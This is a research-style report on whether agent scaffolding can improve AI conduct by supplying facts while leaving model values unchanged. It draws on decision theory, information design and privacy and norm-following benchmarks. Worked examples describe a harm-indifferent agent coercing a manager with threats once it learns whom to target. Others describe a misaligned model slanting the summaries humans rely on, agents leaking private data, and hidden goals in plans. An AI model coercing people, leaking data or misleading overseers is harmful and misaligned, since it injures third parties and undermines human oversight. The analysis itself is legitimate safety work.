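# Can an agent scaffold improve conduct by supplying information and leaving the model's values unchanged?

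## The claim that a scaffold supplies facts and not values

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should come next. Training adjusts the billions of numbers in its neural network, called parameters, that determine how it responds. On its own, the model only answers. Developers make it part of an agent, a system that acts in pursuit of a goal, by surrounding it with ordinary software that feeds it files and messages, calls it repeatedly and turns its output into actions such as sending an email. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this surrounding software "scaffolding".

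Papers differ on what "scaffold" covers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the scaffold, which gives the model its tools, from a "harness" that translates its outputs into actions. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses both words for every fixed part of an agent other than the model's parameters. The wider sense suits the question here, so in this report the scaffold is the whole program that controls what input the model receives, when it runs and how its outputs become actions. The wrapped model is the trained network inside, and the scaffold does not change its parameters.

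Developers build scaffolds mainly to make agents more capable. Some also hope to improve conduct, meaning what agents do and not just how good their reasoning sounds. *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (Shapiro, Li and colleagues, 2023), for instance, puts a layer for moral reasoning above the other layers. It is not obvious how this would help, because the model that does the moral reasoning is often the same model whose conduct needs improving.

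### One pass through the loop

Suppose Priya, a manager, has an office assistant of this kind with access to her mail and calendar. She asks it to move Thursday's project review and explain the change to everyone invited. Tom, the project lead, has a hospital appointment that day and has emailed Priya about his diagnosis. The invitation list includes a client. An agent that deliberates before acting might go through six steps.

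1. Observe. The scaffold shows the model Priya's request, the calendar entry, Tom's email and the list of invitees.
2. Retrieve. The scaffold searches a store of text for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt: the company's rule on health information, say, and an older note in which Tom asks Priya to tell nobody yet.
3. Propose. The model drafts several actions, such as a message that names the illness, a message that says only that Tom is away, and a question back to Priya.
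4. Simulate. The agent predicts what would follow from each draft. The candid message would tell the client about Tom's illness, the vague one would leave some invitees curious, and the question would cost Priya a minute.
5. Score. The agent compares the predicted outcomes, setting a full explanation against Tom's exposure.
6. Act. The scaffold carries out the action with the best score.

The fourth step is consequence simulation. Where the model that will choose also writes the predictions, it is self-simulation.

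The kind of leak that these steps should prevent is common. In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary agent through 240 steps of office and household work and counted 87 privacy failures, 67 of them on steps where the agent had completed its task. Such leaks don't require an attacker. *Capable but Careless* (2026) describes a cooperative agent as leaking because it puts more into its output than the task requires.

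PrivacyFlow, the defence Staab and colleagues built, comes close to the six-step loop. It rates the sensitivity of a request, then drafts a plan that labels each piece of data with its subject and origin. It predicts what each recipient could infer by combining the data with what they already know, and checks the result against the norms of the setting the data came from. It then executes the plan, blocks it or consults the user. PrivacyFlow revises a single plan, whereas the loop compares several. By default, its planner and executor are two instances of the same model.

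### The objection and the reply

Critics focus on that last detail. Here, a model's values are the weights that determine which outcomes it prefers when it has to choose, as shown by its actions. They are flawed if they differ from the weights people have good reason to want, for example if harm to third parties counts for too little. If one model with flawed values runs every step of the loop, it may not search for a rule about health information, may describe Tom's exposure as a minor awkwardness, and may score the candid message highest because Priya wanted an explanation. The extra steps then only give the model's values more places to affect the result.

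Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, philosophers who favour scaffolded agents, raised an early version of this worry in *language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. They imagined an agent built on a future "GPT-10" that develops goals of its own and slips them into a plan for a Valentine's Day party. They thought the danger was small because the model would not know that its outputs were driving an agent, and any scheme it stored in the agent's memory would be in plain English. The first reason is now weak, since the prompts of current agents list the tools the model can call. The second still has some force, but it applies to hidden plans, not to a model that openly gives Tom's privacy too little weight.

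The post *wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* states the objection more bluntly, arguing that unless some part is already capable and aligned (has the goals its makers intend), "you can't build an aligned system out of it". In the comment thread *What do you mean by relatively high P(Doom)?*, a defender of scaffolds answered that a person shares human values although no organ does, and proposed a hard-coded check of every plan by an "ethical module". A critic asked how anyone would ensure that a neural network trained to be the ethical module is ethical. The thread does not resolve that question, and it is hard to see how it could, because the module would itself have to be aligned.

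Engineers working on problems unrelated to ethics have run into the same circularity. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reviews research that found that language models grading text can recognise their own writing, and that the better they recognise it, the more they favour it. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes a loop with no real check inside as "an agent agreeing with itself in a circle", because nothing in the loop carries information the model did not already have. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, adds that self-criticism cannot find what is missing when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge.

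These findings count against a loop that gives the model no outside information. They also point to the information reply, which concedes that a scaffold leaves values unchanged but denies that conduct therefore stays the same. An assistant may give Tom's privacy ample weight and still not know that one address on the list belongs to a client. A lookup in the company directory would supply that fact without changing the assistant's values. The directory is outside the model, so the charge of circularity does not apply. The reply doesn't require good values, either. A model that cares about Tom somewhat, but less than it should, may still choose the vague message once it learns who will read the candid one. The reply requires that the model give the harm some weight, and that a missing or neglected fact kept that weight from affecting its action.

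### Separating information from values

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a standard rule that keeps the two ingredients apart:

```
a* = argmax over a of  Σ_o  P(o | a, I) · U(o)
```

Here *a* is an action, *o* a possible outcome of it, and *I* the agent's information. P(o | a, I) is the probability the agent assigns to *o* if it takes *a*, and U(o) is a number for how much it wants *o*. For each action, the agent multiplies every outcome's probability by U(o) and adds the products. It then takes a*, the action with the largest total.

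Facts enter through *I* and change the probabilities, while values are the numbers in U. When the directory lookup identifies the client, the probability that the candid message reveals Tom's illness to an outsider rises from low to nearly certain. This lowers the message's total if U counts his exposure as bad. If U gives his exposure no weight, the total stays the same, however vividly the scaffold describes Tom's distress. For an agent that follows the rule exactly, free and accurate information never lowers the expected result as measured by its own U. This has a short proof, but it doesn't extend to anyone else's U.

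An observer, though, sees only the action, and one action fits many combinations of P and U. An assistant that names the illness may not have expected the client to read the message, or may have expected it and not minded. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, to desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that thing were true. The agents in that paper store beliefs and goals as separate sentences in a memory file, but the same network processes both.

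Language models fit the rule only roughly. For P, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that in the most capable models, a single number representing a belief was enough to reconstruct responses to 16 different prompts, scoring above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that in medical diagnosis tasks, the probabilities models stated often left out something that influenced their decisions, though the omission was small in the strongest models. For U, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to the choices of seven models and used it to predict about 94% of their further choices. But it also reports a gap between these fitted utilities and the models' behaviour, so a ranking of described outcomes is not enough to predict what an agent will do at work.

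A model's knowledge and values may not be separate at all. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a model trained on human writing absorbs the writers' knowledge and values together and does not separate them when it proposes a solution. Text in a prompt can also carry values as easily as facts. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), agents whose prompts held a three-point statement of openness scored about 12% higher on held-out tests than agents whose prompts held a statement of conservation. An experimenter who changes what the model reads therefore has to check whether the facts or the values have changed.

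### Three causes of bad conduct

Given the rule, the assistant could have sent the candid message about Tom for three reasons. It may have lacked a fact, such as that one invitee was a client. It may have had the fact but not used it, writing as though to colleagues even though the client's address was in the prompt. Or it may have correctly predicted that the message would expose Tom and sent it anyway, because it gave more weight to a full explanation. This report calls these cases a missing fact, an unused fact and an underweighted fact.

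Models often fail to use facts they already have. In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a prompt that stressed discretion. The model classified private information as sensitive 98.0% of the time when asked directly, but leaked private details in 33.1% of cases when acting as an agent. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and dealt only with finishing the task. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), researchers could read the correct privacy norm from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, but the model still disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 scenarios. In *MPCI-Bench* (2026), a test with images, Qwen3-VL-30B recognised the norms well but still leaked images in over 90% of the cases where it should have withheld them.

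It is hard to tell from a model's behavior whether it overlooked a fact or gave it too little weight. Wang and colleagues had models list every flow of information in a task and judge each one before acting. This cut DeepSeek-R1's leak rate from 36.08% to 7.30%, and the researchers then read through the 36 leaks that remained. In 18, the model had spotted the sensitive flow but judged it permissible. In 11 it had judged the flow correctly and leaked anyway, in 3 it had missed the flow, and 4 had other causes, mainly unstable grading. Only the 3 missed flows are easy to classify. A wrong verdict of "permissible" might come from missing information about what Tom had agreed to, or from giving too little weight to whether he had agreed. A leak after a correct verdict might be a mistake or might reflect a preference. A scaffold can remove some of this ambiguity by showing the model the fact and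 its implications at the moment of choice. If the model still acts harmfully, it more likely gave the fact too little weight than overlooked it.

The information reply covers cases where the model lacks a fact or fails to use one it has. Observation and retrieval supply the missing facts, while simulation and scoring make the model work through those it already has. The reply does not cover cases where the model has considered a fact but given it too little weight.

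### Holding one ingredient fixed

Experimenters can test whether information changed an agent's conduct by holding the wrapped model fixed and changing only what it reads. The most precise version of this test is resampling, in which they edit a passage in a recorded transcript and rerun the model from a chosen point. Wang and colleagues used a simpler method that came close to this. They kept the model and the procedure but replaced the model's own list of information flows with the correct list, and GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 8.32% to 4.26%. When they instead stopped the model from writing out its judgements, the rate rose to 11.36%, and the rate for the smaller Qwen3-14B rose from 15.91% to 30.63%. The corrected list gave the model better information, while the written judgements only gave it a reason to use the facts it already had.

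Tests of whole scaffolds are larger but harder to interpret. Across six models and 5,873 tasks, Staab and colleagues found that PrivacyFlow cut the number of leaking steps by 53–80% compared with the same model without it. On the three models where they also tried a plain instruction to preserve privacy, the instruction changed the share of clean steps by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it lowered the share for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This contrast favours the information reply, because working out who would learn what helped far more than asking for more care. Refusals do not explain the reduction in leaks, at least for Gemini 3.8 Flash, where only 26 of 382 repaired leaks came with a newly failed task.

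But PrivacyFlow adds more than information. Its instructions block high-risk disclosures about third parties however useful they would be, and the designers chose that priority. A scaffold's procedures can also affect results. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared game-playing agents and concluded that one scaffold's advantage need not have come from extra facts about the games, since it also prescribed a way of organising notes that other agents had to devise themselves. A gain from a scaffold therefore supports the information reply only to the extent that the experimenters can rule out added rules. It also matters whether the facts were new to the model or it already knew them but didn't use them.

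The reverse test keeps the facts fixed and changes the model. If two models read the same text about Tom and the client and act differently, information alone cannot explain their conduct. The PrivacyFlow results allow a rough version of this test. Without the scaffold, the share of clean steps ranged from 68.1% for Kimi K2 to 89.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With it, the six models ranged from 90.7% to 96.6%. Most of the difference between models disappeared once they all followed the same procedure, which suggests that unequal attention to recipients had caused much of it. However, the models did not work from exactly the same facts. Staab and colleagues noticed that the Gemini models explored the mailbox thoroughly, while GPT-5.4 often read an email or two before making its plan.

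*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a stricter comparison, testing six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a percentage point. The third splits a question into parts, handles them in separate calls and merges the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points while omitting the answer options from most of those calls. On questions that test sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, this scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. Because the questions and scaffold were the same, the opposite results must come from differences between the models. Those differences could be in ability, values or both, and Gringras scored answers to questions rather than actions.

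## When better information leads to better choices

The same scaffold can improve one model's answers and worsen another's, so the information reply needs some account of when a fact helps. That account can start from the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never lowers an agent's expected result, as measured by the agent's own utility. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces the idea to two manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper. One step of the proof depends on whose utility is used to measure the result.

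### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can either choose an action now or learn something first and then choose. Let *e* be one of the things it might learn, P(e) the probability that it learns *e*, and V(a | e) the expected utility of action *a* once it has learned *e*, measured by the agent's own U. The two options are worth:

```
choose now:           max over a of  Σ_e P(e) · V(a | e)
learn, then choose:   Σ_e P(e) · [ max over a of  V(a | e) ]
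```

An agent that chooses now must take the same action whatever *e* turns out to be. Let a0 be the best such action. An agent that learns first can still take a0 whatever it learns, so for each *e* its best action is worth at least V(a0 | e). Multiplying both sides by P(e) and summing over every *e* shows that the second line is at least as large as the first. It is strictly larger if the agent might learn something that makes another action better than a0.

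The guarantee holds on average over everything the agent might have learned, so a single true fact can still mislead it. For example, an assistant might learn that most people on an invitation list are internal and wrongly conclude that all of them are.

Skyrms lists the proof's other assumptions. The agent must be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly and then pick the best action. A wrapped model that leaves a fact unused breaks this condition. Learning must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. The theorem also depends on the version of decision theory. It fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news would be that one had taken it, because an agent following that theory will sometimes refuse free information.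 Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false".

The most relevant exception for an agent that works among other people involves opponents who know what it knows. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a defender can guess which of two states holds or decline to guess, while an attacker moves at the same time. The defender loses 10 if it guesses wrong, so without information it declines and gets 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the answer, the attacker foresees a correct guess and changes its own move. The defender then gets 2, which is less than it would get if both players knew that no help was coming.

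Suppose the people affected judge the result by their own utility, while the agent still picks whichever action has the highest V. The earlier comparison of each informed choice with a0 no longer holds for them, because the agent's new choice is better than a0 by the agent's measure but may be worse by theirs. In *Expected Value of Shared Information for Competing Agents*, Tomasik (2013) shows that when an agent has two possible actions, the value to other people of its learning something is the probability that it switches actions multiplied by how much better the switch is for them, which is negative if the switch leaves them worse off.

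### A fact that repairs conduct

In the earlier example, the assistant has to explain why Priya's project review is moving. Suppose the full explanation, including the illness, is worth 1 to the people who need it. There is a 0.3 probability that an outsider is on the list, in which case the message also does Tom a harm of 4. People count that harm in full, but the assistant gives it a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and so counts it as a loss of 4*w*.

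Without a directory lookup, the assistant expects a value of 1 − 0.3 × 4*w* = 1 − 1.2*w* from sending the message and 0 from holding it back, so it sends if *w* is below 1/1.2, or about 0.833. With a lookup, it knows whether an outsider is on the list. If there is no outsider, it sends whatever the value of *w*. If there is one, sending is worth 1 − 4*w*, so it sends only if *w* is below 0.25. For people, sending without a lookup has an expected value of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while sending only when no outsider is on the list has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

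| Weight *w* on the harm | Without the lookup | With the lookup | Change for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Always sends (−0.2) | Always sends (−0.2) | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.833 | Always sends (−0.2) | Sends only if the list is safe (0.7) | +0.9 |
| Above 0.833 | Never sends (0) | Sends only if the list is safe (0.7) | +0.7 |

At w = 0.5 the assistant's values are seriously flawed, since it gives Tom's exposure half the weight it should, but after the lookup it does what an agent with perfect values would do. Tomasik's formula gives a gain of 0.9, the same as the table, because the assistant switches 30% of the time and each switch prevents a net loss of 3 to people. At w = 0.1 the lookup changes nothing. The assistant knows the fact but still sends the message, because it counts a harm of 4 as only 0.4, less than the benefit of 1. More certainty cannot help, since the probability of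 harm is already 1.

The threshold of 0.25 applies only to this harm. In general, an informed assistant sends whenever the harm is smaller than 1/w. At w = 0.1, it would send despite a harm of 4 but not despite a harm of 40. Supplying facts therefore corrects this kind of agent most reliably when the harm is very large compared with the benefit. Harms between 1 and 1/w are too large to be worth causing but too small to stop the assistant. This range runs from 1 to 2 at w = 0.5 and from 1 to 10 at w = 0.1, and it disappears only at w = 1.

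Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, prove a similar but more general result about when a person should let a better-informed agent choose for them. The person should prefer the agent's choice in every possible decision problem only if learning what the agent believes and wants would bring them to agree with its ranking of actions. The condition is much weaker for a limited range of problems, which is why people sensibly hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. The range of problems also matters for an assistant with w = 0.5, since facts are enough to make it behave well if its work mostly involves harms of 4, but don't improve its behaviour if the harms are mostly 1.5. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility. They concede that neural networks may not, but expect less transparent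 systems to make the problem harder.

A weak hint can make an assistant's choices worse, a risk that a conclusive lookup does not carry. Suppose an assistant has nearly the right values, with w = 0.85. Uninformed, it holds back, which is also what people want. The scaffold then supplies a hint that half of the time lowers the probability of an outsider from 0.30 to 0.28 and half of the time raises it to 0.32. At 0.28 the assistant narrowly prefers to send the message, but people still prefer that it hold back, because the message is worth 1 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.12 to them. On average the hint leaves people 0.06 worse off, whereas a full lookup would have left them 0.7 better off. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves that when someone delegates a choice to an agent with different preferences, and both would have taken the right action to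 begin with, moving the agent from poor to moderate information can leave the person who delegated worse off. A scaffold with unreliable retrieval could therefore do more harm than one with no retrieval, at least when the agent was already being cautious.

### A fact that makes conduct worse

In the message case, a conclusive lookup at worst left the agent's conduct unchanged. But information can make conduct worse when ignorance is all that keeps an agent from doing harm.

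Suppose an agent wants an approval and gives no weight to harm. Only one of two managers can grant it, and the agent considers each equally likely to be the one. It could coerce either of them by threatening to publish something private. The agent gains 1 if it coerces the right manager, but loses 1.5 if it coerces the wrong one, because that exposes the plan. Either manager would suffer harm of 5 if coerced.

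Without the scaffold's information, the agent expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 from coercion, so it abstains, and the outcome for people is 0. The scaffold then retrieves a staff directory that names the right manager. Coercion now gains the agent 1 for certain, so it coerces, and the outcome for people falls from 0 to −5.

Good's theorem holds throughout this case, since the directory entry was worth 1 by the agent's own measure. The entry was also accurate, innocuous and much like the lookup that protected Tom. The agent doesn't need to be certain either. If a hint points to the right manager with probability *q*, coercion is worth *q* − 1.5(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above 0.6. Some concern for the manager would have stopped the agent. If it gives the harm a weight *w* above 0.2, the value of coercion, 1 − 5*w*, is negative, and the agent abstains even when it knows whom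 to threaten.

Tomasik concludes from the formula that sharing information tends to help you if the other agent currently opposes the policy you favour, because you have little to lose if it changes its mind. Sharing may hurt you if the other agent supports your policy but doesn't share your values. The coercive agent is in the second position. It abstains because it doesn't know which manager to threaten, and you can't tell this from its past conduct, because abstaining out of ignorance looks the same as abstaining out of concern. The arithmetic alone is enough to show that true information can do harm, and researchers have also recorded language-model agents putting accurate facts to harmful use.

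The problem remains even when the informed agent does not make the final decision. Green (1982), in *Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer*, modelled a planner who commits in advance to how it will act on reports from an agent with different preferences. Giving the agent better information can leave the planner worse off, because the agent slants its reports to suit itself. Green also found that the better source never hurts the planner if both the old and the new source allow only two possible observations.

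### Steering an agent by choosing what it learns

If some facts help and others do damage, a designer might try to choose which ones to supply. Economists call the theory of this Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a sender who fixes a rule in advance for turning the state of the world into signals. The receiver knows the rule, sees the signal, updates its probabilities and does what is best by its own utility. Once a signal exists, the sender cannot distort or conceal it. Kamenica (2019) contrasts persuasion with two other ways of influencing behaviour: changing people's preferences over actions through incentives, and making an outcome easier to achieve. Persuasion does neither and works only through information, so it closely resembles the information reply.

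In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants just verdicts. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that reveals everything leads to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can raise this to 60% by choosing a less revealing investigation and reporting the result honestly.

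The message case at w = 0.5 has the same numbers. The assistant holds back if the probability of an outsider is at least 1/(4w) = 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 it is indifferent, and the theory assumes that it then does what the designer prefers.) Suppose the designer wants it to hold back as often as possible. Under full disclosure, it holds back 30% of the time. Instead, the scaffold could show a warning in every case with an outsider and in three-sevenths of the cases without one. The warning would appear with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the warnings would come from cases with an outsider, so a warning would raise the assistant's probability of an outsider to exactly 0.5, and the assistant would hold back 60% of the time.

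No other rule does better. Averaged over all signals, the assistant's updated probabilities must equal its starting probability of 0.3, or it would expect its starting estimate to be wrong. Every signal that makes it hold back has to raise the probability to at least 0.5, so such signals can appear at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time. For an assistant with w = 0.1, the required probability would be 1/0.4 = 2.5, and since no probability exceeds 1, no signal makes it hold back.

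The pooled warning makes the assistant hold back more often than full disclosure does, but it leaves people worse off. With the warning, the assistant sends 40% of the time, always to a safe list, and people get 0.4. Full disclosure gave them 0.7, because the assistant also sent the useful messages that the warning suppressed. The pooled warning can also fail if the assistant's weight is slightly lower than assumed, because Kamenica and Gentzkow's optimal signal leaves the receiver exactly indifferent. If the true weight is 0.45 instead of 0.5, the assistant needs a probability of about 0.56 to hold back, so it ignores the warning and sends every time, which returns people to −0.2. Full disclosure would have worked at any weight above 0.25.

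Pooling can still help people when harms vary in size. Suppose an assistant has w = 0.1, and the message is harmless with probability 0.6, does harm of 4 with probability 0.3 and does harm of 40 with probability 0.1. If the scaffold reports the exact harm, the assistant holds back only when the harm is 40. People gain 0.6 from the harmless messages and lose 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 from those with harm of 4, a total of −0.3. If the scaffold reports only whether there is any harm, the assistant expects a harmful message to do harm of 13. It counts this as 1.3, which is more than the benefit of 1, so it holds back all harmful messages. People then get 0.6, so the vaguer but equally true report improves conduct more than the exact one.

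But the designer chooses which cases the assistant can't tell apart, working backwards from the action they want. The signals are true, but the designer's values determine which ones are sent, so an improvement of this kind is poor evidence for the information reply. The method also requires that the agent can't find the withheld information, and many assistants can search the same files as the scaffold. It counts as persuasion in Kamenica and Gentzkow's sense only if the model knows the rule for sending signals. A model that took every warning as a report of an actual outsider would have false beliefs.

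*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) reverses the roles, making a misaligned AI the sender and a human the receiver. The AI sees a string of ones and zeros. The human wants to guess each digit correctly, while the AI wants the human to guess "one" as often as possible. Yachbes and Tardos consider the signalling rules that are best for the AI and pick the one among them that is best for the human. Even under that rule, the human's score is at most 1.5 times what it would be with no signal. The result bears on any scaffold in which the wrapped model writes the summary that a person relies on to approve an action.

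### When the designer does not know the agent's values

In the examples above, the designer knew *w*, but designers of real agents mostly don't. Economists have recently begun to study how much information to give an AI whose values are uncertain. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers a risky treatment that is worth 1 when it helps a patient and −1 when it does not. The designer fixes how many patients in each group receive the treatment and how informative the patient data may be, and an AI then picks the patients. The AI either shares the designer's goal or wants the exact opposite.

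If the designer puts no limit on the data, every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case. In a group where 4/9 of patients would benefit, treating that share yields 4/9 if the AI is aligned and −4/9 if it is not. A designer who puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case values this at −1/9 and would do better to ignore the AI and treat nobody. Suppose the designer instead treats only 1/6 of the group and chooses data that can identify a patient as certain to benefit but can never lower anyone's estimated chance of benefiting below 1/3. The best case is now 1/6 and the worst is −1/18, which the same designer values at +1/36, so using the AI is now better than treating nobody. The restriction is designed to let an aligned AI find patients who will benefit while preventing a misaligned one from finding patients who are sure not to. For groups in which most patients would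 benefit, the restriction is reversed.

This restriction does not transfer directly to the office assistant. Fudenberg and Liang's misaligned AI wants the designer's payoff to be as low as possible, so it would use data on who would be hurt to choose targets. An assistant with w = 0.5 prefers less harm to more, so the same data leads it to spare Tom. The coercive agent is indifferent to harm, so the fact's effect depended on whether it served the agent's goal. The right limits on information therefore depend on how the model's values are flawed as well as how badly.

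Mattsson and colleagues suggest sorting facts by who could use them, which doesn't require settling that question. In one of their games, a defender and an attacker both hear whatever an AI announces about four equally likely states. In two of the states, knowing the truth lets the defender win, and in the other two it lets the attacker win. If the AI announces every state, the defender gets 1/2 on average, the same as with no announcements. If it announces only the states that favour the defender, the defender gets 3/4 and the attacker learns nothing it can use. A scaffold designer could likewise pass on facts that help a well-disposed model and that a badly disposed one could not exploit. By that standard, it would be good to tell an assistant that might be like the coercive agent that Tom's list includes an outsider, but not which manager grants approvals. This sorting soon becomes difficult,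 though. Mattsson and colleagues point to a proof that finding the best public signal for a defender is NP-hard even in a restricted class of security games, meaning that no known method solves large cases efficiently. An office assistant also reads many facts whose possible uses nobody has listed.

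## Retrieved norms and descriptions of the people affected

Two kinds of text seem especially likely to improve an agent's conduct: norms that apply to the situation and descriptions of the people its action would affect. A norm here is a shared expectation about how to behave in a setting, for example that guests stay out of their host's bedroom. A scaffold can retrieve norms. It can take descriptions from files or cameras, or ask the model to write them.

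### How retrieval works and what it can lose

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) describes the standard design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program picks the few documents in a collection that are most relevant to a query. The language model then receives an instruction, the documents and the query as a single prompt. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to supply norms to agents in simulated homes and streets. Its version has five steps, and each can lose something that Priya's office assistant would need.

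1. Index. Software cuts the collection into passages of up to 800 characters and turns each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. If nobody wrote a norm down, no search will find it. A badly placed cut can also separate a rule from its exceptions.
2. Query. The scaffold writes a search request from the task instruction, the visible objects and the location. A query about moving a project review might never mention health, in which case the search has little reason to find the company's rule on health information.
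3. Ranking. The search program takes the 500 passages closest to the query, a second model reorders them, and the top five survive. A rule about who may move meetings could easily outrank the one about medical details.
4. Insertion. The scaffold puts the five passages at the front of the prompt as hints. The model can't see what came sixth, and may not be able to tell which of the five matters.
5. Planning. The model has to recognise that a passage applies to the situation and change its actions accordingly. It can read the right rule and still plan as if it hadn't.

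Ranking alone can leave out many of the documents needed. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured what share of the documents needed to check a claim ranked in the top five. A search that ran several queries in a row found 16.8% of them, and a carefully tuned version found 49.7%.

Zhao and colleagues searched *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of about 155,000 norms. Paid crowd workers in the United States wrote them by naming circumstances in which a behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Small changes in circumstances can reverse a norm. For example, it is typically okay for a waiter to drink soda, and okay to drink soda while working, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. A passage that matches the query in all but one detail can therefore give the wrong answer. Outside raters judged only about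 half of a sample of entries fully correct, partly because people know different customs. One annotator knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at New Year, while another marked the same behaviour as unexpected.

### Reaching a goal without breaking an unstated norm

NormAct consists of 550 computer-generated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In every scene the agent can reach its goal while either following or breaking a norm, which the instruction doesn't mention. The agent might have to clean a floor, where the norm is to put the mop back afterwards, or look for a friend's ball that is lying in someone's bedroom. It gets a first-person view of the scene and a map with numbered objects, and replies with actions from a fixed list, such as opening a door or speaking to someone. Zhao and colleagues checked that every scene has at least one sequence of actions that reaches the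 goal and respects the norm. They scored only the actions, so an agent fails if it writes about politeness and then jumps the queue.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each received every scene with three versions of the instruction. The first gave only the goal, such as going to a trash bin across the road. The second added a category cue, a broad reminder to follow traffic rules. The third stated the specific rule, which was to use the crosswalk.

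Agents given only the goal reached it in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. The category cue raised compliance to 43.9%, and the rule raised it to 63.8%. Agents did both in 20.3% of trials with only the goal, 34.5% with the cue and 50.6% with the rule. They never put the mop back without a cue, but did so half the time when told to. They respected the private bedroom in 0.7% of trials without a cue and 71.3% with the rule. When someone was standing near a toy the agent wanted, the broad reminder alone raised compliance from 38% to 90%, so the agents must already have known what considerate behaviour would be.

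These gains only partly support the information reply, because both cues are also requests. An agent told to use the crosswalk learns something about what its user wants, and may comply for that reason alone. A fairer test would add facts about the scene without asking for anything.

### Retrieved norms compared with a description of the scene

Zhao and colleagues ran that test with Gemini 3 Pro as the fixed model. They compared the three instructions with three other additions: five norms retrieved from NormBank, a short human-written description of the scene, and a cue written by a small vision model called NormPredictor. The last column of the table shows the share of trials that reached the goal without following the norm.

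| Added to the goal and the picture | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal | Reached the goal but broke the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% | 19.5% | 58.1% |
| Five retrieved norms | 24.5% | 23.1% | 60.5% |
| Category cue | 43.5% | 43.5% | 35.4% |
| NormPredictor's cue | 50.2% | 46.0% | 28.2% |
| Description of the scene | 67.1% | 50.2% | 17.3% |
| The rule itself | 70.4% | 59.6% | 15.3% |

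Retrieval helped by only 2.9 percentage points, or about 16 of 550 scenes, and with one run per scene, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Zhao and colleagues didn't check whether the retrieved norms suited the scenes, so it is unclear whether the search found the wrong norms or Gemini didn't use the right ones. There is some reason to suspect the search, because the query listed objects and a location, while the norms often depended on relations, such as who was already talking to whom.

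The description worked almost as well as the rule. For the queueing task, it states that several people are already standing in an ordered line near the pickup point, and the agent has to work out what follows. Zhao and colleagues kept only scenes in which the relevant evidence was visible, so the description drew the agent's attention to a fact already in its input. Compliance rose by 45.5 points. Gemini must therefore have supplied the norm itself and given it enough weight to act on. In the terms used earlier, most of its violations came from unused facts, which counts in favour of the information reply.

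The result probably overstates how much descriptions help, though. The people who wrote them knew which norm was under test, and mentioning the line suggests to the reader that it matters. Some descriptions go further, such as the one for the bedroom, which comes close to stating the rule when it says that the agent needs to consider whether to enter although the door is open. Gemini may also have failed to see some details in the picture, in which case the description gave it visual information that its planning had lacked.

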